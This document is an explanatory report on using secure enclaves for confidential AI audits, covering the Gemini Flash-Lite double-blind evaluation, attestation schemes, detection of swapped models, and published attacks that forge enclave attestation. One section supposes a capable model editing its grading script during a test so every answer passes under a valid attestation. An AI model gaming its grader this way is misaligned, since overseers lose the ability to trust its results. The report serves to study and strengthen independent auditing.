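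The researcher could also see GPT-2's whole architecture. This was harmless because GPT-2 is public, but the code that runs a closed model reveals how its layers are built and connected, which developers try to keep secret. Trask and colleagues suggested deferred execution, in which the researcher writes instructions for the model and the software carries them out later, inside the enclave. The test did not include this method.

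The arrangement was designed to hide the institute's questions from Anthropic, but Anthropic could read the evaluation code. If the code contains the marking scheme, it can reveal what the questions are about. For example, a reader could guess the topic from a scoring function that searches each reply for the name of a particular reagent. Beers and Toner reported in 2025 that OpenMined was developing a way for researchers to keep their code private.

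Larger models pose a further problem. GPT-2 fits on one GPU, since even its largest version has about 1.5 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 80-gigabyte H100s. Those GPUs would have to exchange data constantly, and the timing of their messages could reveal something about the model.

Beers and Toner concluded that scaling up would take significant engineering but that the "foundational research challenges" had already been addressed. Trask and colleagues' list of future work doesn't support the second claim. It includes research into how timing can leak information and how to hide a model's architecture, and a developer would want both problems solved before putting its best model into a shared machine.

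### Agreements with governments

The UK's involvement in the test grew out of an earlier agreement. In late 2023, the government's new Frontier AI Taskforce named OpenMined as one of 11 partner organisations. Several of the others, including Apollo Research and ARC Evals, specialised in testing models, while OpenMined was to build infrastructure for safety research across governments and AI organisations. The taskforce announced at the same time that its work would continue in the new AI Safety Institute.

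The 2024 test appears to be the only published result of the partnership. Neither Anthropic nor the UK institute took part in the 2026 evaluations with Google, in which the outside testers were a non-profit and Singapore's AI safety institute. The UK institute may have done further work without announcing it, since a government body that tests for biological and cyber risks has reasons for secrecy.

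The United States followed in March 2026, when its standards agency, NIST, announced in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) a research agreement between OpenMined and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI. A CRADA, or cooperative research and development agreement, lets a federal laboratory share staff and equipment with an outside partner but not pay it. CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft to study how to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential.

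NIST expects the findings to inform voluntary standards and best practices. The only concrete example it gives is measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity, which suggests that the early work may concern private workplace data more than the secret weights of a closed model. Neither partner appears to have reported results yet.

OpenMined's other public-sector projects mostly concern data rather than audits of AI models. They include work with United Nations statistics agencies and a study of student retention under the NAIRR pilot, a US scheme that gives researchers access to AI resources. OpenMined credits a multi-year commitment from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving with supporting the enclave work from the early prototypes to the 2026 evaluations.

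## The 2026 double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

In the summer of 2026, two outside organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed Google model, on questions that Google had not seen. The model ran inside an enclave on Google's cloud. Unlike the GPT-2 rehearsal, the test used real secrets from both sides, Google's model weights and the testers' unpublished prompts.

Isaac and colleagues announced the runs on 27 August as the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. *Double Blind Evals*, by Trask and colleagues, cites a precedent in medicine, where MedPerf, a testing platform from MLCommons, had already evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in the same Google cloud service. "Frontier class" is also a generous label for Flash-Lite, which Google had sold since July 2025 and, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*,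 had described as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. Its weights were still a trade secret, though surely not Google's most valuable one.

### The two runs

The first tester was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. It took its prompts from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. MLCommons counts over 24,000 prompts in AILuminate, in twelve hazard categories, and has published 1,200 of them as a demonstration set. AVERI used prompts from a reserve that no model had processed. These prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers who wrote them had signed strict confidentiality agreements, and MLCommons had not shared the prompts widely even with its own working groups.

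The second tester, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Such a set could include ethnic or religious insults that a general benchmark would miss. Trask and colleagues don't say who graded the replies or give any other detail about this run. According to OpenMined, Google could not see either tester's prompts or the model's responses to them.

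AVERI's run used a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Intel's enclave technology, TDX, does the same job as the AMD technology in the 2024 test. PySyft handled the submissions and approvals, and Google's model server ran Flash-Lite. The server received prompts through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same computer, so it didn't need a network connection, although a local socket doesn't by itself stop a program from opening one.

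The published set-up reveals a little about the model's size. An H100 of this type has 80 gigabytes of memory. If that memory held all of Flash-Lite's weights at two bytes each, a common format, the model has fewer than 40 billion weights.

### From launch to graded replies

Trask and colleagues' procedure largely follows the 2024 test. Both parties check the enclave's signed report, upload their assets and code, and approve the code before it runs. The main change is that each party may black out parts of its code before the other reads it. Parties that use a standard chat interface can also skip the mock versions, and they agree in advance whether one or both of them will receive the result.

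In the general design, the enclave returns only aggregate scores to the evaluator, but AVERI received the model's replies. It encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies, and had its own staff read and grade them outside the enclave. Its marking scheme therefore never had to enter the enclave, whereas Anthropic could read the evaluation code in 2024. Google risked little by releasing the replies, since any customer can prompt Flash-Lite and read its replies. With an unreleased model, a developer might insist on releasing only scores.

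AVERI had only black-box access to the model, sending prompts and reading replies, even though the evaluation ran on the same machine that held the weights. Trask and colleagues mention that some safety tests require reading or steering a model's activations, but the pilot included none of these.

Afterwards, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research. Nobody published a safety score. Isaac and colleagues direct readers to the technical report for the "methodology and findings", but that report has no findings about how safely the model behaved.

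Publishing a failure rate would not have revealed any of the prompts, so the method did not require withholding it. The omission also fits poorly with advice from the evaluators' peers. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), a network of government AI institutes that includes Singapore's asks evaluators to report enough for others to understand and trust their results. Outsiders can learn from the Gemini pilot that a double-blind test is feasible, but not whether Gemini passed.

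### Approving code that one party cannot read

The two millionaires could each read the whole program before sending their balances, but in an audit the developer and the auditor may both have code they want to hide.

Trask and colleagues start from the fact that secret code consists of ordinary steps. Suppose a developer's model contains this block, in which `W1` and `W2` are tables of weights:

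```
def block(x):
    y = matmul(x, W1)
    y = relu(y)
    y = matmul(y, W2)
    return add(x, y)
```

The function `matmul` multiplies two tables of numbers, `relu` turns negative numbers into zeros, and `add` adds two tables. All three come from public libraries that anyone can read. The secret is which steps the developer chose and in what order. The auditor therefore sees only this:

```
def block(x):
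    [redacted: calls only functions on the allow-list]
```

The allow-list contains the functions that both sides have accepted as harmless. A program called syft-restrict reads the hidden lines inside the enclave and confirms that they call nothing else. If the developer had added a line such as `send_to_server(x)`, the check would fail, because `send_to_server` isn't on the list. The auditor can approve the block without knowing what it computes, because none of the permitted functions can send data out of the enclave or write it anywhere that another program would send it from, so no combination of them can either.

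The method also lets the auditor hide its scoring code from the developer. The list then has to be stricter, because the auditor receives a result and could hide stolen data in it. A score with 15 decimal places has room for about 50 bits, or three weights at 16 bits each. Copying a model with 30 billion weights at that rate would take 10 billion runs, which is impractical. But a few runs could reveal smaller secrets, such as the number of layers. The parties can prevent this by rounding the score and limiting the number of runs.

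An allow-list also can't stop leaks through timing. Using only allowed functions, a developer's hidden code could do unnecessary multiplication whenever a prompt mentions a certain pathogen, and whoever hosts the machine could notice that the reply took longer. This would take deliberate sabotage, and it would reveal a question's topic more easily than its wording. It is more of a concern when the developer is also the host, as Google was.

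The checker has to refuse any code whose function calls it can't identify before the code runs. PySyft is written in Python, which lets a program assemble a function's name while it runs, so a checker that only searches for forbidden names would miss some calls.

### Google's place in the chain of trust

Isaac and colleagues say that the set-up lets the parties "cryptographically verify" that the prompts and the model stay private. The technical report, which has several of the same authors, is more careful and lists three ways the pilot fell short of the design.

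| The design | The pilot | Whom AVERI had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden code calls only functions on the allow-list | Some of Google's own functions remained, and AVERI could neither inspect them nor rely on the allow-list to vet them | Google's programmers |
| Anyone can rebuild the software above the chip's firmware and get the same hash | Google publishes the expected hashes, but each build of the operating system uses a private signing key, so outsiders can't reproduce it | Google's build process, which outsiders have validated |
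| Each party checks the chip's signature itself | Google's services signed and checked the attestation report | Google's attestation service |

The first shortfall matters most because Google's uninspected functions had access to the secret questions, which the model had to read in plain text to answer. Trask and colleagues explain that rewriting Flash-Lite to use only open-source layers was too much engineering for the project. They told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement. The pilot therefore tried only part of the allow-list, the main new idea in the design.

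Breaking an enclave normally takes collusion between the cloud host and the chip maker, but in the pilot Google could in principle have done it alone. It could have hidden a leak in one of its own functions, altered the operating system before release, or had its attestation service approve a machine that should have failed. AVERI could have reduced that last risk by checking Intel's signature itself. There is no evidence that Google did any of this.

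The pilot still protected the prompts better than a promise not to log them would have. They stayed out of Google's ordinary record-keeping systems, and leaking them would have taken planning, probably by several people. That protects well against carelessness and a single curious employee, but much less well against a company determined to cheat. The arrangement seems proportionate for AVERI's prompts, which came from an industry benchmark. A government with a classified test of cyberattack skills would have good reason to ask for stronger protection.

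The pilot is weaker evidence than it seems that the enclave can protect model weights. The weights never left Google's own cloud, and a normal interface would have hidden them from AVERI just as well. Running the enclave on another company's machines would be a harder test of a developer's confidence in it. Google would no longer host the evaluation of its own model, but it would have to trust the enclave with its weights as much as AVERI trusted it with the prompts.

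### A model that tampers with its own test

Trask and colleagues hope attestation would also detect a very capable model altering its weights, sandbox or harness (the program that gives it tasks and records its answers) during a test, such as a test of its cybersecurity skills. A hash taken at launch can't detect changes made afterwards.

If a model solving coding tasks inside an enclave found the script that grades its work, it could edit the script so that every answer passes. The attestation would not reveal the change, because the processor hashes the software before the test begins and nothing hashes the script again. Even if the auditor asked for a new report, the chip would sign the same values as before. The auditor would receive a perfect score with a valid attestation, which would make the false score more convincing.

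*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports 28 problems, eight of them severe, in an enclave system run by WhatsApp's owner, Meta. One was a hole of this general kind. The system loaded some configuration files after the chip had taken the system's fingerprint, so a malicious insider could have used one of those files to make the machine load hostile code at start-up without changing the fingerprint. Trail of Bits found the problem by examining the system, and attestation alone would not have revealed it.

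Some protection of the kind Trask and colleagues imagine is possible, but it has to be built separately. Linux can check each block of a read-only disk against a stored hash whenever a program reads it, and refuse the block if it has changed. Intel's enclaves have registers that software can update after launch, so a harness could use them to record each file as it opens it. Neither measure covers a program already in memory or weights already on the GPU, and a model that had taken over the harness could stop the recording.

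Keeping the grading out of the model's reach is safer, as AVERI did by decrypting and grading the replies elsewhere. Even then, a model might exploit a badly written task without altering any files, and every hash would still match. The pilot provides no evidence either way, since Flash-Lite only answered prompts.

### Secret questions can still be bad ones

Running an evaluation in an enclave can keep the prompts secret, but it doesn't ensure that they test safety well. MLCommons warns that a good AILuminate result means only that the test found no critical weakness, and that a model that does well may still be unsafe. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to assess, so the prompts differ from what real users type. Results also vary considerably with the choice of prompts and with errors by the automatic graders.

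AVERI's run probably had wide margins of error as well, because it was small-scale. If an auditor sends 100 dangerous prompts and gets no harmful reply, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. With 1,000 prompts and no failures, it could still be 0.3%. Hiding the prompts also doesn't remove a broader limit on such tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the AI safety group Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

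Secrecy also makes a poor test harder to spot. Researchers can find the ambiguous questions and wrong answers in a public benchmark, but only a few people ever see the AILuminate reserve. A developer can also train its model to refuse requests like the 1,200 public prompts, so the model may do well on the hidden prompts without having seen any of them.

The reply to this objection is that secrecy is meant only to rule out one explanation for a good score, that the model trained on these exact questions. People can judge the quality of the questions in other ways. MLCommons publishes its hazard categories, method and demonstration prompts, so outsiders can assess the test without reading the hidden prompts. An auditor can also compare a model's results on the public and hidden prompts, much as the ARC Prize Foundation does with its public and semi-private tasks. A model that refuses 99% of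 the public prompts but only 90% of the hidden ones has probably learned the public set.

That comparison needs published numbers and consistent grading. MLCommons normally grades replies with a group of AI models trained for the task, whereas AVERI used its own staff, so a score from AVERI would have been hard to compare with the public AILuminate grades of other systems. The technical report also gives the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one passage and 1.4 in another.

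Even a mediocre test has a practical benefit. Prompts sent through a developer's interface may be compromised after one use. If the enclave worked as intended, Google still does not know AVERI's prompts, and MLCommons can use them again on the next model.

### A developer that can't see the questions

A developer that can't see the questions also can't check how the auditor graded the replies. Suppose the auditor reports that 12 of 200 replies were harmful, but the developer suspects that four of those were harmless, perhaps because the model described a poison's symptoms but not how to make it. The developer has no way to contest those grades, and a mistaken report could delay a release or damage the company's reputation.

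The auditor could disclose only those 12 prompts and replies, which would use up 6% of the test and keep the rest secret. It could also ask a second organisation to grade the replies independently and publish how often the two agreed. It is desirable for the developer to lose some control here, since a developer that can challenge every grade can also wear the auditor down. The Gemini pilot left this problem unresolved because AVERI's report stayed confidential.

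The other worry is that an auditor, or someone who has stolen an auditor's credentials, could ask the model for help with a real attack without the developer seeing the exchange. A double-blind test hides the kind of traffic that Anthropic stores for 30 days to detect misuse. The danger was small with Flash-Lite, since anyone could already use the model. It would be far greater with a version that had lost its refusals or was skilled at hacking, but auditors of dangerous capabilities most want to keep their prompts secret when testing such versions.

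At the approval step, the developer can require the code to run one fixed batch of prompts, which rules out open-ended conversation, and can cap the number and length of the replies. The parties could also keep an encrypted log, to be opened only if there is evidence of abuse and only with keys from both the auditor and a third party. A filter inside the enclave would be less useful, because it would also block legitimate test questions. These controls limit how much harm a bad auditor could do, but the developer would still have to choose its auditors carefully.

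Another option is to return to a trusted intermediary. In July 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, started a programme in which some participants submit datasets and others submit models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. NIST runs the tests in a sequestered environment and promises that nobody will train on the data. It can investigate disputed scores because it holds the questions, but participants have to trust it with their datasets and models. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. A trusted agency may well be enough for subjects like these, and the extra work of an enclave makes more sense when the two sides can't agree on anyone to trust.

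### AVERI's funding

Google did not pay AVERI. Brundage told a user of X that AVERI "didn't take any compensation for this work", MINT Research reports. AVERI refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives, but several of the companies, including Google DeepMind, let it use their models for free. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target by its launch. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, some employees of leading AI companies, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator.

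This arrangement creates less of a conflict of interest than a fee from the company under test. But AVERI still depended on Google for access to the model, and an evaluator that wants future access has a reason to be agreeable. AVERI's mission is to promote outside audits, so it also had an interest in the pilot's success. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule under which companies pay for audits but don't choose the auditor. The second option would address the access problem as well as the funding problem.

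The organisations involved were closely connected in other ways. Of the technical report's 30 authors, 15 list Google as an affiliation and four list AVERI. The lead author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined, and OpenMined thanks Google for early funding and Brundage for guidance. Nobody in the group was likely to look for reasons to call the pilot a failure. To their credit, the report states the weaknesses plainly enough for a critic to use them.

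### Larger models and other hosts

Flash-Lite fitted on a single GPU, but the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues say the next milestone is to use clusters of machines with encrypted links between them, together with deferred execution, the method they proposed in 2024 for hiding a model's architecture. They report no timings for the Gemini runs, but say the project needed a lot of coordination between people. A cluster would add the overhead of encrypting traffic between machines, and the code that runs a model across it would probably contain more proprietary functions for an allow-list to handle.

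Two months before Google's announcement, Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave services, described a similar system, a "verifiable clean room" for AI audits. The auditor supplies a dataset and the code to run it, the developer supplies its weights and the software that serves them, and only the agreed results are released. Google was the developer, the cloud provider and the checker of the attestation in its own audit. Tinfoil has a commercial interest in its proposal, but using a host with no stake in the model would remove one of those three roles from Google.

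## Attestable Audits and the link from the audited model to the deployed one

AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave set up for the purpose. Customers use the model through Google's ordinary interface and have to trust Google that it is the same one. Any audit of a closed model has this gap, because the result applies to one set of weights and the developer can start serving another the next day, deliberately or by mistake.

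*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to link the audited model to the deployed one. The auditor's test runs in an enclave, which publishes a signed score along with a hash of the weights. Users can later check that the model answering them has the same hash.

### From a sealed test to a signed reply

The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test questions and the scoring code, which nobody else will see. The procedure then has three steps:

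1. **Prepare (optional).** The developer checks an enclave's attestation and uploads its encrypted weights. The enclave makes a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and so needs less memory. It signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and the copy, and returns the copy to the developer in encrypted form.
2. **Audit.** A fresh enclave receives the model from the developer and the questions and code from the auditor, all encrypted. It runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can tamper with the rest of the enclave, and outputs a single overall score. It then signs and publishes a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the weights and the test.
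3. **Inference.** The developer serves the model from another enclave, which fetches the published statements and shuts down if the weights don't match them. A user's software checks the attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. The reply comes with a signed statement that links the weights, the prompt, the reply and the audit score.

| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
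| Developer | The score | The questions, the scoring code and users' prompts |
| Auditor | The score and the weights' hash | The weights |
| Regulator | The questions, the scoring code and the score | The weights |
| User | The reply, the score and whether the hashes match | The weights and the questions |
| Everyone else | The score, the hashes and the enclave's software | The rest |

A user could show a regulator a signed reply as evidence that an audited model had misbehaved. Schnabl and colleagues also give the example of a self-driving car operator who could prove after an accident that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

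Because the developer couldn't read users' prompts, a company such as Anthropic would have to move its monitoring for misuse inside the enclave.

The signed statements go into a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone secretly alter old ones. The log shows that a published score is genuine, but some scores may never reach it. An operator who expected a bad result could disconnect the machine before the enclave published anything, then try again with another version of the model. A regulator could make this harder by requiring developers to register each audit in advance, as medical journals require for clinical trials.

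### The cost of the prototype

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclave had no GPU, so they reduced the weights to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news summaries) and ToxicChat (messages that include attempts to provoke toxic replies). They then repeated the runs on ordinary processors without an enclave and on a GPU using 16-bit weights.

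| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to a reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor ($5.80 versus $2.61), because it needed a larger rented machine to get its four cores. It ran only about 10% slower than the same four cores without an enclave.

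Attestable Audits also reports a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the run without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). Based on the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. At the reported speeds, 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours in the enclave and about 8 minutes on the GPU.

Most of that penalty comes from doing without a GPU. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a similar Llama model on an H100 with and without enclave mode. Enclave mode reduced throughput by 15% with one request at a time and by less than 3% with 64 at once. Schnabl and colleagues' guess that a production version on GPUs might cost about five times as much as ordinary serving therefore looks pessimistic for small models. However, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about verifying AI systems, describes current enclaves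 as typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

The enclave did not noticeably change the scores. The 1.2-point gap in MMLU accuracy between the two four-core runs is well within what chance could produce on 500 questions. The GPU's lead of 7.5 points is probably real, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to heavier rounding of the weights and a difference in how much text the model could process at once.

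That lead is a problem for the preparation step, which lets a developer audit the quantized copy and serve the original. The signed statement proves that the copy was made from the original, but not that the two behave alike. If the copy is less capable, a test for dangerous abilities will understate what the public model can do. In a separate comparison, Schnabl and colleagues found toxic replies in 10, 12 and 11 of 500 cases at 2, 4 and 8 bits. With so few toxic replies, a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

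Amazon both designs the Nitro hardware and rents out the machines, so it could cheat on its own. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several makers so that users can choose whose signature to trust, but a flaw in any one enclave could then leak the weights and the questions.

### Same weights, different behaviour

The weights determine how a model responds to the text it receives. The service around the model controls that text, how the software picks each word of the reply, and whether the reply reaches the user. A developer can change all three without changing the weights' hash.

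A system prompt, the hidden instructions that a provider puts before the user's message, can change a model's replies enough that they seem to come from a different model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that flags a service whose replies don't look like those of the model it advertises. The test flagged one provider of the open model Qwen3.8-27B, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of those with longer ones, although the weights were presumably right.

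Faults in the serving software can have similar effects. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a bug at Anthropic that stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen. For weeks, the company's models sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in English replies and made obvious syntax errors in code. A check of the weights would have passed throughout, assuming the bug didn't change them.

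Safety filters are usually programs separate from the model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* mentions "trusted users" with exemptions from the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Two customers could therefore use identical weights, one with the filter and one without, and see the same audit score. A model with tools for running code or browsing the web can also do harm that a text-only model can't.

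The developer could put the system prompt, the filters and the sampling settings inside the enclave's measured software, so that the attestation would cover the whole package. This would work for anything that stays fixed, but not for web pages or other outside services that a model uses, because their contents change.

Routing is easier to handle. A provider under heavy load might send some requests to a different model, and a single check at the start of the day wouldn't catch this. The design by Schnabl and colleagues attaches a statement to every reply, so a user would notice the switch, as long as the provider serves all its traffic from enclaves.

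### When an audit goes out of date

A user who sees a mismatched hash can't tell whether the developer corrected one weight or retrained the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* treats evaluation results as no longer valid for a modified version. This rule is safe but strict for a service that changes often. If the hash covers the system prompt and the developer edits the prompt every week, users will see weekly mismatches and learn to ignore them. If it covers only the weights, it will still match after important edits to the prompt.

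One answer is to rerun the audit after every change to the model. The auditor can reuse its secret questions, and at the prototype's GPU price, 500 questions of 250 tokens each would cost about 15 cents. Experts who spend weeks looking for dangerous behaviour can't repeat their work so easily, so a frequently updated model could have a current benchmark score but an expert assessment several versions old. Repeated scoring also lets a developer try many versions and release the one that happens to do best.

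An auditor also needs to know when a closed model has changed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes using only the model's replies. They look for prompts on which two next tokens are practically tied for most likely. With the randomness turned down, the model sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, but a small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and one token starts to win nearly every time. They found such prompts easily for most of the services they tested, and their method costs a thirtieth as much as existing ones. An auditor could run the check daily and repeat the full audit when it detects a change, though it would give little idea of what had changed.

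### Testing for a swapped model without an enclave

Providers can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one they advertise, and some resellers appear to do so. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers don't. They checked 24 model offerings from three resellers with a fingerprinting tool, which compares a model's replies to chosen prompts with those of known models. Eleven failed the check and another three deviated substantially.

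In fingerprint tests by Zhang and colleagues, two services sold as GPT-5 most resembled a small open model called GLM-4-9B. Another, sold as GPT-4o-mini, resembled Qwen2.5-7B, which scores within two points of the real model on a set of hard science questions, so that benchmark would have done little to expose a swap. They acknowledge that fingerprints are probabilistic. Their evidence concerns resellers and doesn't show that any developer has swapped its own models.

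They also tested two detection methods on services they had set up themselves, so they knew which ones had swapped the model. The fingerprinting tool missed 5% of swaps and flagged honest services 3% of the time. The other method, from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), measures how often a service's replies match those of a trusted copy, token by token, and compares this with how often the trusted copy's replies match each other. It missed 18.67% of swaps and raised false alarms in 4.67% of cases.

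A provider can make a model swap much harder to detect by replacing only some of the replies. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a 70-billion-weight model's replies with those of a quantized version, the equality test detected the change no more often than its 5% false-alarm rate. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style were right about half the time on quantized versions, no better than guessing. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

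The test by Mei and colleagues is designed to detect partial swaps. It measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the replies together, so the test first corrects for any shift common to the whole batch. It then counts the replies that still stand out and raises an alarm when the count exceeds a threshold of five to eight, depending on the model and the length of the replies. In a batch of 200 with 10% swapped, about 20 replies come from the substitute.

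With 200 requests and 10% of the replies swapped, the method detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on any of 26 apparently honest services, and the requests cost less than 16 cents per audit. But when the replies were long and the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, it raised an alarm at most 7% of the time, even with a quarter of the replies swapped. This matters for audits because an older or slightly altered version would be a likely substitute if a developer replaced the audited model. The figures come from a company's preprint about its own method.

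The test also needs the advertised model's weights, which an outside auditor of a closed model doesn't have. The auditor could instead collect replies from the public service and send them to an enclave holding the audited weights, and the enclave would return only the number of replies that stood out. The developer could then keep serving the model from ordinary machines. But an undisclosed system prompt could trigger false alarms, as it did with Qwen3.8-27B. Many models also write hidden reasoning before they reply, and the enclave couldn't calculate how likely a reply was without that reasoning.

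### Rerunning the model to check its replies

Verifiable inference requires more from the provider but gives a stronger check. A language model chooses each token partly at random, starting from a number called a seed. If the provider and a verifier agree on the seed, the verifier can rerun the same weights on the same prompt and should get nearly the same reply. Rounding differences between machines prevent an exact match, but over 98% of tokens matched in tests by Karvonen and colleagues.

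After 300 tokens, the method could tell a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly, rating a batch from the copy as more suspicious than an honest batch in over 99.9% of comparisons. When the provider also sent a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations, two tokens were enough. A fingerprint on its own proves less, though, because a provider could write any text it liked and then run the model over it to produce a valid fingerprint. The seed check was weaker on a larger model when the provider and the verifier used different GPUs, and it struggled to detect a slight increase in randomness in that setting.

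*VeriLLM* (2025) applies a similar idea to networks of independent machines that serve a model together. Any participant can check the work with about 1% extra computation. The system detects quantized models, truncated replies and forged outputs with high probability.

For a closed model, the verifier would have to be the developer or someone the developer trusts with the weights. Developers have their own reasons to run such checks, since an insider or intruder might tamper with a deployed model. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that replies come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which has so far exposed one rare, harmless glitch. Anthropic's roadmap doesn't include a way for users or auditors to run the check.

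Anthropic could give outsiders much of what Schnabl and colleagues designed by publishing the hash of the weights an auditor tested and attaching a signed hash to each reply. Users would have to trust the company's signing key. Removing the need for that trust would require an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof.

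## Published attacks on secure enclaves

An audit in an enclave depends on the machine's operator being unable to see inside it. Trask and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* that even a cloud provider that physically inspected the memory could not recover the data. The paper cites none of the earlier work in which academics took secret keys out of protected Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing less than $1,000.

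The auditor and the developer rely on the enclave to keep its memory secret and to produce genuine attestations. Attacks published since autumn 2025 have broken both guarantees.

### What the attacks achieved

WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks from autumn 2025, targeted SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. Each needed a device attached to the server's memory and worked only on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, read protected memory and obtained the keys that sign attestation reports. With those keys, its researchers said, a hacker could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Battering RAM could also change protected memory and worked on AMD's SEV-SNP too. Its device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, one of the universities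 behind the attack.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the WireTap attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. They copied an attestation key from an Intel server whose security status was fully up to date, and could then sign a false report for any machine. They also got past the GPU check by presenting another computer's NVIDIA report as their own. A language model chat application then passed attestation while running without an enclave. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they took a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but they do not report forging an AMD attestation.

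*DDRop*, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, followed in September 2026. It exploits the fact that the memory encryption Intel and AMD use on servers does not check that data is current, so an attacker can make an enclave read old data as if it were new. On Intel's TDX with default settings, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) read a victim's protected memory without changing the victim's attestation status. They also gave their own rogue virtual machine the launch fingerprint of a trusted one, so that it passed attestation. TDX's stricter integrity mode would not prevent that forgery.

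DDRop is an attack on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP that uses $159 worth of parts. An attacker who already controls the server's software needs only one brief visit to install them. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers call it the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The effect on SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Even without a forged report, DDRop could harm an audit through stale memory, for example by defeating a policy that limits code to a single run.

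Two attacks needed no physical device. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked in April 2026. It let a malicious host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports, and Tom's Hardware reported a success rate of 100%. *TDXRay* (2026) describes a software attack on Intel TDX by a host that controls the underlying system. The attack is related to cache attacks, which infer what a program is doing from traces it leaves in shared hardware. The researchers behind *TDXRay* warned Intel in November 2025, along with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies that rely on enclaves for private AI services.

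| Attack | Chips affected | What failed | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Chip makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeons | Secrecy of memory, which exposed the attestation key | Physical | About $1,000 | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | The same Intel chips; AMD SEV-SNP | Secrecy and integrity of memory | Physical | Under €50 | Out of scope |
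| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Secrecy of memory; on Intel, also attestation | Physical, plus control of the host's software | Under $1,000 | Out of scope |
| TDXRay | Intel TDX | Secrecy | Control of the host's software | None | Intel notified in 2025 |
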